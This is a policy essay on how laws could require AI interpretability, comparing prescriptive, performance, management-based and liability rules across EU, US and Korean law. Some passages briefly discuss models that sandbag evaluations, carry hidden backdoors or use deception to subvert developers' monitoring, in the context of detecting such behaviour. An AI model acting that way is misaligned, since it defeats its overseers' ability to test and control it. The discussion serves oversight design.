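# Performance-Based and Prescriptive Rules for AI Interpretability

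## Interpretability duties and the four kinds of rule

Most current artificial intelligence systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted by an automated training process. Nobody writes the rules that such a system follows, and even its developers usually cannot tell by inspection why it gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. Explainability means giving a person reasons for a particular output, such as a refused loan, whether or not those reasons come from the model's internals. An interpretability obligation is a legal duty to look inside a model for the causes of its behaviour, or to show someone else the findings.

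A legislature that wants developers to understand their models can choose among four kinds of rule. It can require a particular technique, require a result and let developers choose the technique, require developers to plan and document their own search for problems, or penalise harm after it occurs without requiring understanding. Regulators of food, chemicals, pipelines and oil rigs have faced the same choice for decades, and scholars of regulation have worked out when each option tends to succeed. Their theory carries over to AI with one serious complication. Regulators would most like to require that a model have no dangerous hidden behaviour, but nobody yet knows how to measure that well.

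### An unsettled vocabulary

Laws and standards use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely. In technical specification TS 6254, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) concede that the field's terminology is inconsistent and use "explainability" for both ideas. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, nearly reverses the definitions above. It associates explainability with the mechanisms behind a system's operation and interpretability with the meaning of its output in context.

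The confusion has practical consequences. In *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability*, a 2022 think-tank critique, Grady pointed out that a draft of the EU's AI Act called for "explainable" systems in one place and for users to be able to "interpret" the output in another. Grady calls a model interpretable if its designer can trace how its inputs and weights determine the result. A single decision tree, which reaches a conclusion through a short series of questions, is interpretable in this sense, but a random forest, which combines the answers of perhaps thousands of trees, is not, and neither is a neural network. Under this definition, a duty to use interpretable models would ban many of the best-performing systems. If interpretability is an investigation rather than a property of the model, no such ban follows, because a developer can have a duty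 to study an opaque system without a duty to replace it.

Researchers mostly use "interpretability" to mean the investigation of how a model works. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, the study of a network's components, such as neurons and layers, and the causal role of each. Its two most important tools for regulation are circuits and probes. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour. They test the proposal by disabling components, or by swapping in activity recorded on a different input, and checking whether the behaviour changes. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from the model's internal activity, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, caution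 that researchers can mistake a probe's correlation for causation, because the model may not use the information the probe detects.

### To whom the duty runs

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that calling a system interpretable makes little sense without naming the person who has to interpret it. They distinguished six roles around a machine learning system. A law is most likely to give a claim to the person a decision affects, the official or employee who oversees the system, or the regulator who examines it.

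An applicant denied a bank loan wants to know why, and what they can change or contest. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives such applicants, for certain automated decisions, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. ISO/IEC observe that such an explanation is more useful if it focuses on what the person can control, and that it may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. An explanation can therefore serve the applicant well but provide poor interpretability. The applicant's and lender's interests also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game a system they understand too well. Grady adds that different explanation algorithms can give different explanations, and that the provider chooses the algorithm.

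A human overseer has to decide whether to rely on an output or override it. The examples in the ISO/IEC specification include a judge wondering how far to trust a risk score and a doctor considering whether to overrule an unusual automated diagnosis. Both need reasons for the particular output they are reviewing. Tomsett and colleagues doubt that access to a system's internals is much help to decision-makers who do not operate the system themselves.

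Regulators need both explanations and access to the model. After an accident, they may have to reconstruct a past decision, which requires that the developer stored the explanation or can regenerate the same one. They may also want to rerun the system with altered inputs, which requires the version of the model that was running at the time. Storing that version is expensive if the model updates continuously. Before release, regulators face the harder question of whether the model will do something harmful in circumstances nobody has tried, which an explanation of a single past output can't answer.

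Even the wording of a finding depends on the reader's role. To test whether circuits could support filings under the AI Act, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) translated each circuit into one statement for an overseer and another for an affected person. The overseer's statement starts with the circuit's dominant layers and its size, while the affected person's starts with the part of the input that mattered.

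*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a wider separation for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little supervision. Compliance with explanation duties for agents is likely to depend on reconstructing their inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes, which a developer could do from logs without looking inside the model. Logs are a much weaker substitute for looking inside when a regulator asks what a model might do next, so interpretability in the strict sense is needed mainly for the duty owed to the regulator.

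### Means or ends, one pathway or the whole problem

Regulators and scholars have dozens of names for types of rule. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on safety in dangerous industries, instead classifies rules by two distinctions. The first is whether a rule requires a means, such as an action or technology, or an end that the firm must attain or avoid. The second is whether it targets one contributor to the problem or the problem as a whole.

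American car regulation uses both narrow and broad targets. Hundreds of federal standards deal separately with lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection, each of which affects how often crashes happen or how severe they are. The same agency regulates fuel economy by setting an average that a manufacturer's whole fleet must reach, leaving weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the manufacturer. The Academies call narrow targets "micro" and broad ones "macro".

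Combining the answers to the two questions gives four kinds of rule. The table gives an example of each for AI interpretability. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a particular trigger. The 80% figure is only an illustration.

| | Commands a means | Commands an end |
|---|---|---|
| Targets one causal pathway | Prescriptive rule (micro-means): run a circuit analysis of how the model handles dangerous requests, and file the result | Performance rule (micro-ends): detect at least 80% of the backdoors that an outside team has planted in copies of the model |
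| Targets the whole problem | Management-based rule (macro-means): keep a written programme for finding hidden failures, act on it and review it every year | General duty (macro-ends): answer for any harm that the model's concealed behaviour causes |

The detection rule is an ends rule even though detection is not the final goal. One of the Academies' examples of this kind of rule is a demonstration that everyone can get out of a building within a set time. An evacuation drill measures a capability without a fire, and a test with planted backdoors similarly measures a developer's ability to find hidden faults. The detection rule is still a micro rule because backdoors are only one way a model can conceal harmful behaviour.

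The strengths and weaknesses that the National Academies attach to each type apply to AI roughly as follows. An inspector can easily check whether a developer ran the prescribed circuit analysis, but the analysis is only distantly related to the harm the legislature wants to prevent, and the developer must keep running it even after a better method appears. The detection rule is closer to the harm and lets developers choose their method, but someone has to build a test that is affordable and reliable enough to enforce. A management-based rule suits outcomes that are hard to measure directly, though a small firm may lack the staff to run such a programme and an agency may lack the staff to judge one. The general duty targets the harm itself, but firms may take it too lightly because they expect no accident or because bankruptcy limits what they would pay. Where the harm could be catastrophic,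 the Academies warn that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control.

A disclosure duty's place in the grid depends on its purpose. The Academies would class a legal duty on developers to publish their interpretability results as micro-means if it is meant to help customers choose better, and as macro-means if it is meant to make the developer's own managers confront a risk.

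### Why the usual labels mislead

The most common labels in regulatory debate, "prescriptive" and "performance-based", are unreliable. The US pipeline safety regulator, which sponsored the National Academies' 2018 report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, had long called its own rules on pipeline integrity "performance-based". Those rules require operators to run a management programme but set no limit on leaks or ruptures. According to the full report, many committee members started work thinking that such rules required a safety outcome, and some of the people who briefed them thought so too. The label "performance-based" therefore appears in two different cells of the Academies' chart of common usage.

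In *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of the National Academies report, the committee attributed the mix-up to flexibility, because performance rules and management-based rules both let firms choose their own methods. The committee also suspected that the term "performance-based" has political appeal, since a reform presumably stands a better chance if its sponsors call it that. Some people the committee heard from also used "prescriptive" loosely, for genuine performance rules that only one technology could satisfy.

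The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a law orders developers to assess hidden failures, write a plan and publish a summary, a developer could comply fully without detecting any failures. Such a law may look performance-based because it names no technique. One can test whether it is by asking which measured outcome, if any, would put a developer in breach.

A rule's level of detail is separate from its type. The National Academies treat a rule's type and its structure within that type as distinct decisions, although regulators make them together. "Use suitable interpretability tools" and a forty-page protocol for circuit analysis differ in detail, but both command a means. Likewise, "detect backdoors reliably" and "detect 80% of planted backdoors while wrongly flagging no more than 2% of sound models" both command an end. Schuett and co-authors discuss the level of detail in AI regulation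 as a choice between rules and principles. Strictness is separate from both type and detail. A regulator can require a technology or a result whether it wants to halve a risk or cut it by nine tenths.

Existing AI law specifies ends in very little detail. Lan and colleagues describe its transparency requirements as outcome-oriented and open as to method. They cite Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires enough transparency for those who deploy a system to interpret its output, and note that the required level is unclear even according to the accompanying guidance. *Transparent AI* (2025) states that most regulatory documents do not specify how to evaluate explainability or which metrics to use. Without such measures, developers have little guidance on what to achieve, and regulators have little they can enforce.

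### Two conditions for choosing

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) treats much of the choice between kinds of rule as a question of cost. It begins with a hypothetical government that can research, monitor and enforce for free. Such a government would have no reason to prefer one kind of rule, because it could write an endlessly detailed list of technologies and revise it whenever technology changed, put exactly the right price on every harmful output, or evaluate every firm's internal plans. Real governments have to pay for information. Firms can usually find out more cheaply how their own operations cause harm, but they lack the motive to act on that knowledge or reveal it. The regulator's task is to use the firms' knowledge at the lowest total cost to regulator and firms.

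That cost depends on how expensive it is for government to measure the social output (the harm or benefit itself, or a proxy that tracks it closely) and on how alike the firms are. Coglianese and Lazer call a sector homogeneous only if most firms operate in similar ways at a given time and their technology tends to stay stable over time.

Where measurement is cheap and firms differ, performance rules work best because each firm can find its own cheapest way to reach the required result. Where measurement is expensive but firms are alike and their technology is settled, the regulator can look for one good solution and prescribe it. This works well for corrosion in steel pipelines, which has a well-understood cause. A low-voltage current applied to the pipe prevents corrosion under a wide range of conditions, and both US and Canadian regulators require it. Where measurement is cheap and firms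 are alike, either kind of rule is viable, though Coglianese and Lazer expect performance rules to be more cost-effective in general, since firms stay free to improve on the standard solution.

Management-based regulation has its strongest theoretical justification when measuring results is expensive and firms differ widely. No single technique suits every firm, and the regulator has no result it can enforce. American meat inspection came close to this situation when the main worry became microbes, which inspectors can hardly detect by sight and smell. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require processors to analyse their own hazards and control them at critical points in production.

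Coglianese and Lazer qualify their scheme. They note that good management might outperform the available technologies even in a uniform industry, and that in the hard case the benefits will be realized only if the regulator can make firms take the public goal seriously in their plans, which is a problem of enforcement. Their scheme leaves out the general duty, apart from a remark that liability alone is sometimes inadequate. Fifteen years later, the National Academies were more cautious about matching rules to conditions at all. They found that claims for each type of rule too often rested on anecdote and that systematic evidence was lacking, and they told regulators to consider their own capacity for enforcement as well.

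### Where AI interpretability falls

AI firms are only partly alike. The companies that train the largest language models use much the same architecture, so at any one time a technique that suits one will often suit another. The wider group that uses AI varies far more, and the scenarios that Tomsett and colleagues work through range from web advertising to bail hearings and military targeting. Change over time is the greater obstacle to a prescriptive rule. Lan and colleagues consider the objection that new methods replace old ones too quickly for standards to be worth writing, and answer that general approaches such as circuit discovery will last. That is a reasonable defence of the community guidelines they propose, but a statute that compels one method needs more stability, because they want researchers to keep revising the guidelines and auditors not to trust them until they have been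 tested in practice.

Measurement is the worse problem. A regulator wants to know that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) judges the verification of such claims largely unsolved, even for models whose parameters are public. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes full mechanistic understanding of agents on long tasks as far beyond current capabilities. Analysts can also disagree about much smaller questions. Mahale ran one circuit-finding toolkit on GPT-2 small, a tiny language model by current standards, under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a usable statement about the model, the statements from two picked at random contradicted or differed from each other 73.2% of the time. The study covers one model and one task, so the figure may not hold for larger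 systems, but the task is standard in the field, and agreement ought to be easiest there.

The worst failures are also rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a model is safe. Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who both worked on the National Academies' report, observe in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that a reduction in the risk of major incidents is particularly difficult to demonstrate when such incidents are complex and rare.

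AI interpretability provisionally falls under management-based rules, because measurement is difficult and the technology changes fast. This placement depends on the failure in question, since a close proxy can make measurement easier. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide, where a regulator can project a plant's emissions from its inputs without a detector on the chimney. A planted backdoor might serve as a similar proxy, because the team that planted it knows the right answer and can score a detection method against it. That helps only if success on planted faults predicts success on faults that arise by themselves. The National Academies met the same difficulty with industrial near misses, and warned that such data, though useful for monitoring, may correlate too weakly with major accidents to support an enforceable outcome rule. Narrow targets are more promising. *Trustworthy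 Agentic AI* considers the study of particular safety-critical circuits, such as those responsible for following harmful instructions, a tractable near-term goal. A performance rule could become workable for one well-specified failure of that sort long before anyone can write one for hidden behaviour in general.

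## What current laws ask developers to show

The AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and South Korea require explanations, documents, access for evaluators and plans for managing risk. A developer can meet most of these duties without studying its model's internal workings. None of the laws prescribes an interpretability technique or sets a score that a developer's understanding of its model must reach.

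The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most relevant wording. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A firm that sells credit-scoring software is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III), or because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law (Annex I). A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including large language models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how their developers can comply.

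The table places the main duties on the grid. "Prescriptive" here means that the law requires disclosure or access but lets the developer choose the technique used to produce the information.

| Duty | Words that decide its place | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13(1): design of the system | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | Performance rule in form, with no measure |
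| AI Act, Article 13(3): instructions for use | "information to enable deployers to interpret the output" | Prescriptive (disclosure) |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c): human oversight | "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output" | Performance rule in form, with no measure |
| AI Act, Article 86: affected persons | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Prescriptive (disclosure) |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(b): technical file | "the general logic of the AI system" | Prescriptive (disclosure) |
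| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(e): technical file | "assessment of the technical measures needed" | Part of a management-based regime |
| EU Code, Measure 4.1: risk tiers | tiers that "are measurable" | Management-based, with a pass mark that the provider writes |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.4: evaluators | "as appropriate, access to model activations" | Prescriptive (access) |
| California, SB 53: published framework | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" listed risks | Management-based |
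| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 34 | a plan for explaining results, as far as technically feasible | Management-based |

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of Articles 13 and 14(4)(c) did not change.

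Article 13(1) looks like a performance rule, because it describes an outcome and names no technique. Its next sentence requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, with a view to the provider and deployer meeting their other obligations under the Act, and does not specify how much is enough. A provider therefore has to look up those obligations to find out whether its system complies, but they set no score for interpretation either.

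Article 13(3) sets more concrete requirements for the instructions for use. Among other things, the instructions must describe the system's technical capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and must give deployers the information they need to interpret that output. Both items begin with "where applicable". Read literally, the list doesn't require a provider to build an explanation feature, and a provider whose system lacks one has nothing to describe under the first item. Any pressure to build one has to come from the vaguer duty in Article 13(1).

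Article 14(4)(c) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a requirement that a regulator could measure. Providers must deliver the system so that human overseers can "correctly" interpret its output, which implies that their interpretations can be scored. A tester could show overseers outputs whose correct interpretation is already known and count the mistakes, but the Act does not require such a test. It mentions available "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what to take into account, and it qualifies the whole list of oversight abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate".

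Article 15, on accuracy, requires providers to declare their system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The required level of accuracy is still only "appropriate", but an inspector can check the declared figure. If a provider declares 95% accuracy and the system achieves 80% under the same test, the discrepancy is evidence of a breach. Articles 13 and 14 contain no similar requirements for how well people can interpret the system.

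### Explanations and technical files

Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output the right to ask the deployer to explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A bank may therefore owe an explanation of a model that another company built, and it will depend heavily on what that company disclosed. The right builds on older duties, such as the duty to give people access to information about automated decisions under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the duty of American lenders to send notices when they refuse credit. Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to match the computation inside the model.

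Annex IV lists what providers must put in the technical documentation they keep for the authorities. Point 2(b) covers the system's general logic, its main design choices, what it is designed to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters. For a scoring formula with ten inputs, a provider can show the relevance of each parameter in a short table. For a neural network with billions of parameters, such a list would be useless, and the Annex does not specify what to provide instead. In a circuit study, Mahale tried to turn findings about a model's internals into statements for this kind of file. A provider can also describe only the model's architecture and training objective.

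Point 2(e) of Annex IV requires providers to assess and document the human oversight measures their own system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. Like Article 17, it is a management-based rule. Article 17 is a typical example, requiring a documented quality management system that covers design control, testing, risk management and responsibilities. Under the amended Article 11, smaller companies can supply the Annex IV material in a simplified form.

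In most cases the provider also judges its own compliance. Under Article 43, providers of systems in seven of the eight Annex III categories, including hiring and credit scoring, follow an internal control procedure with no outside assessor. For biometrics, the eighth category, an outside assessor must examine the quality system and the documentation if the provider has not fully applied an official standard. Authorities can still demand proof of conformity from any provider. But there is no agreed test of transparency, so an authority and a provider could disagree about what counts as "sufficiently" transparent, and each would be relying on its own reading of the word.

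### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The 2026 amendment mainly affected timing. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, it delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the separate transparency duties in Article 50 still took effect on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. Those duties are about telling people that they are dealing with AI, and have little to do with understanding a model.

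The delay gives European standards bodies more time to supply the detail that the Act lacks. Under Article 40, the law presumes that a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on about ten subjects, including transparency towards users and human oversight. As of July 2026, the data sheet in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed the standards on both subjects as under development. The one finished standard it listed for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, so providers still lacked an agreed standard for how transparent their systems must be.

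The draft transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, will apply across sectors. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary on a standards website, describes it as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. Because the standard has to cover uses as different as credit scoring and border control, it is unlikely to set a single numerical pass mark, though it could tell providers how to set and test their own.

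The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is further along. DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment in August 2026, and the comment period ended on 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clause 5.6 on the interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools, with subheadings on support and training material for the people who oversee the system. The neighbouring clause on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, has a subheading on testing. If the headings are a fair guide, the draft treats correct interpretation mainly as something for providers to support with tools and training, and over-reliance as something to test for.

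Better measures may have to wait for a later version of the standards. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the final formal vote on an AI standard if the public comment stage goes well. They would then hold the comments for the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, any request for a scored test of interpretation would have to wait until then.

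The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 if suitable standards are not available. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. This is hard to establish for transparency, because two explanation tools can only be equivalent on some scale, and the Act does not provide one.

### Model internals in the EU Code of Practice

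The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and signing the Code is one way to show that they do.

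The chapter's final text of July 2025, available in Zacherl's unofficial edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), does not contain the word "interpretability", but it refers to model internals in several places. The most direct reference is in Appendix 3.4, which requires that teams evaluating a model have adequate access to it, including, "as appropriate", its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result) and its raw output scores. Probes and circuit analyses need this material. Under the appendix, evaluators must also get computing power and time, typically at least 20 business days. However, a provider could satisfy the access clause even if no one learned anything from the activations.

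Independent outside evaluators are entitled to the same kind of access when they take part in the main evaluation before release. For those who study a model once it is on the market, the Code lists access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning the model produces, but not to activations.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Interpretability researchers particularly want to catch this kind of deception. The techniques the appendix names are adjustments to how testers run, prompt and retrain the model. Interpretability could serve the same purpose, but the appendix does not mention it. The appendix also sets no required detection rate, so a provider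 whose tests catch nine in ten sandbagging models and one whose tests catch two in ten could both claim to have minimised the risk with the best methods they knew.

The Code's other references to interpretability are optional or indirect. It lists lack of explainability among the possible sources of risk that providers must consider. Its glossary suggests that evaluators could strengthen their results with reasoning traces that reflect the model's "inner workings". Its examples of evaluation methods include "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault to study it. These closely resemble planted failures, but the Code does not require providers to use them or to report a detection rate.

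The Code's "state of the art" standard could eventually require providers to use interpretability without any change to the text. The Code defines the term as the forefront of relevant research, beyond what the industry already accepts as best practice. If probes became the most reliable way to detect sandbagging, a provider that ignored them would find it harder to argue that its evaluations met the standard. The provider would first judge whether probes had become the most reliable method, and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, would have to be able to contest that judgement.

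### Reports in place of performance indicators

For a time the Code looked as though it might include performance measures, but the drafters dropped them in March 2025. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) wrote that the draft had no key performance indicators, that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version.

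The drafters did not give a reason in that passage, but a likely one appears in their drafting principles on the same page, which say that measures should resist circumvention, partly by avoiding unnecessary proxy terms or metrics. The worry is reasonable, because a developer might train a model to do well on whatever the regulator counts. By leaving out indicators, the drafters gave up the most obvious place to require a detection rate, though indicators would not necessarily have made the Code a performance rule, since they can count audits or staff hours as easily as detected faults.

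The final Code replaces these with a Safety and Security Model Report. Before release, the provider must send the AI Office a detailed justification for considering the model's risks acceptable, along with the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access and resources that evaluators had. It must also describe the limitations of the safeguards. The Code gives the example of training on bad behaviour that makes later bad behaviour harder to spot.

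The AI Office thus receives an argument with evidence, which its staff must assess case by case. This takes more expertise than checking a number. In a statement accompanying the final text, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and its whole implementation team to 200.

The Code's one roughly numerical element is in Measure 4.1, which requires providers to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and use them to decide whether a release is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed only if it is. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide how much risk is acceptable. It still sees some value in the arrangement, because a provider that has set its threshold in advance cannot quietly relax it just before a launch. However, the tiers measure dangerous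 capability, so a provider could place its model precisely on a scale of skill in biology or hacking without knowing whether the model hides anything.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was enacted in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. As enacted, it does not require interpretability. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and respond to incidents. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. Interpretability would be an obvious tool for addressing that risk, but developers can choose another.

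SB 53 also requires a developer to notify the state if its model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Developers can report only the incidents they detect, so one with poor detection methods will have fewer to report than one with good methods. The act does not require a minimum ability to detect such incidents.

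New York's RAISE Act does not require interpretability either. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a broad performance-based rule that gave no measure of what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

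South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, to draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used in training. The Act requires these explanations only as far as is technically feasible. Developers therefore do not have to promise explanations that nobody can produce, but the duty is weakest for opaque models, which are the hardest to explain. A developer's obligation could grow as interpretability methods improve, provided that somebody tracks what has become feasible.

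### Whether these laws are already outcome-based

Lan and colleagues describe the AI Act's transparency requirements as outcome-oriented, which is a fair reading of the wording. The Act does not require developers to use today's interpretability techniques.

A performance rule in the strict sense also needs a measure, a pass mark and a test procedure. Articles 13 and 14 have none of these. SB 53 and the EU Code require developers to set their own thresholds, but these concern dangerous capabilities or levels of risk. None of the texts sets a threshold for how well a model must be understood, or requires developers to set one.

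An inspector can establish some clear breaches from records. A signatory that failed to send the AI Office a Model Report would break its commitments under the Code. A Californian developer that ignored its own published framework would violate SB 53, and a provider with no Annex IV documentation will violate the AI Act once the high-risk duties apply. But a developer that examined its model with weak methods, found nothing and reported this honestly would be hard to fault under any of these rules, even if a better method would have exposed a backdoor.

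Legislators often state a purpose first and leave the numbers to standards, guidance and court decisions. The AI Act is designed this way, and a future standard could require overseers to interpret a set share of test outputs correctly. But the Act's transparency articles concern the people who use a system's outputs, so even a precise standard under them would measure how well deployers interpret those outputs. A required rate for detecting hidden failures would fit better under the duty to evaluate general-purpose models, where the Code's drafters chose to rely on reports.

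## Rules that name a technique

A prescriptive interpretability rule requires a developer to use a particular technique, regardless of what the technique reveals. A legislature could name a method for examining a finished model, such as circuit analysis. It could also restrict firms to building models whose reasoning anyone can follow. The closest existing equivalent to either is guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* lists eleven model types as broadly interpretable, including decision trees and linear regression, and four as broadly black boxes, including neural networks. It advises organisations to avoid black boxes when they process social or demographic data, and it names tools for explaining the black boxes they do use. The guidance is not binding,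 but a legislature could turn its lists into a statute with little redrafting.

### The case for naming a technique

An inspector can easily check compliance with a prescriptive rule, as the National Academies note, because the inspector only has to confirm that the developer took the required step. The agency does not have to design a test or decide how much understanding of a model is enough. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which applies regulatory theory to the most capable AI models, also describes specific rules as easier to enforce than broad principles.

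Firms also know what to do when a rule names a technique. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues generally favour performance rules in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, but they accept that a firm under a design standard can be confident it complies once it has implemented the design. A provider reading Article 13 of the AI Act has no such confidence. Small firms may value this confidence most. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of regulators and scholars, recorded the view that some firms would rather have exact instructions than pay to search for their own way of meeting a target.

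If every developer files results from the same technique, a regulator should be able to compare the filings, spot outliers and track a model from one version to the next.

The last premise is that firms will build skills they would otherwise neglect. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that universities train researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build an interpretable model. A legal duty would give these organisations a reason to hire such analysts.

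Participants in the 2002 workshop suggested that design standards might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. They also acknowledged that hardly anyone had measured how the types of rule compare in practice. Some uses of AI are clearly high-risk. Whether any interpretability technique is known to work well depends on the kind of model, and the case is strongest for models simple enough to read.

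### Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions

In the 2018 paper, Rudin considered a mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin's later statement for the US Senate, proposes a firmer version that would ban black boxes from decisions with serious personal consequences unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. The ban would cover at least bail and parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. It would apply where the outcome is uncertain and the data are tabular, meaning they fit in a spreadsheet. It would exempt models that are 100% accurate and results that a human can easily check.

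"Interpretable" here describes the model itself, as it does for Grady. The alternative is to keep the black box and attach an explanation, but Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, so the firm wouldn't need the original. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody can tell which cases those are.

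Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that takes in more than 130 factors. A machine learning algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. The alternative also requires fewer entries, which leaves less room for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS surveys will contain a mistake. Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published the formula, so in this case the rule would mainly address secrecy.

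*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a 2024 paper that Rudin co-wrote, uses the Rashomon effect to explain how three rules can match 130 factors. The effect is the existence of many different models that predict about equally well. The paper recommends interpretable models as the default where outcomes are noisy, as future arrests are, and where such models have already done well on similar problems. Complexity helps more when the right answer is certain, as it is when the question is whether a photograph shows a chair. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the same distinction and lists computer vision and language among the problems where neural networks brought large gains.

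Other studies suggest that simpler models can perform worse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with an additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input. The black box scored 0.917 and the additive model 0.900 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker when the result depends on many inputs acting together.

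A gap of 0.017 is small, but a law that says "equally accurate" must specify how large a gap it allows. The black box would be permitted if the law required accuracy to be exactly equal before banning it, but prohibited if the law allowed a tolerance of 0.02. A legislature also could not sensibly name one type of interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will default.

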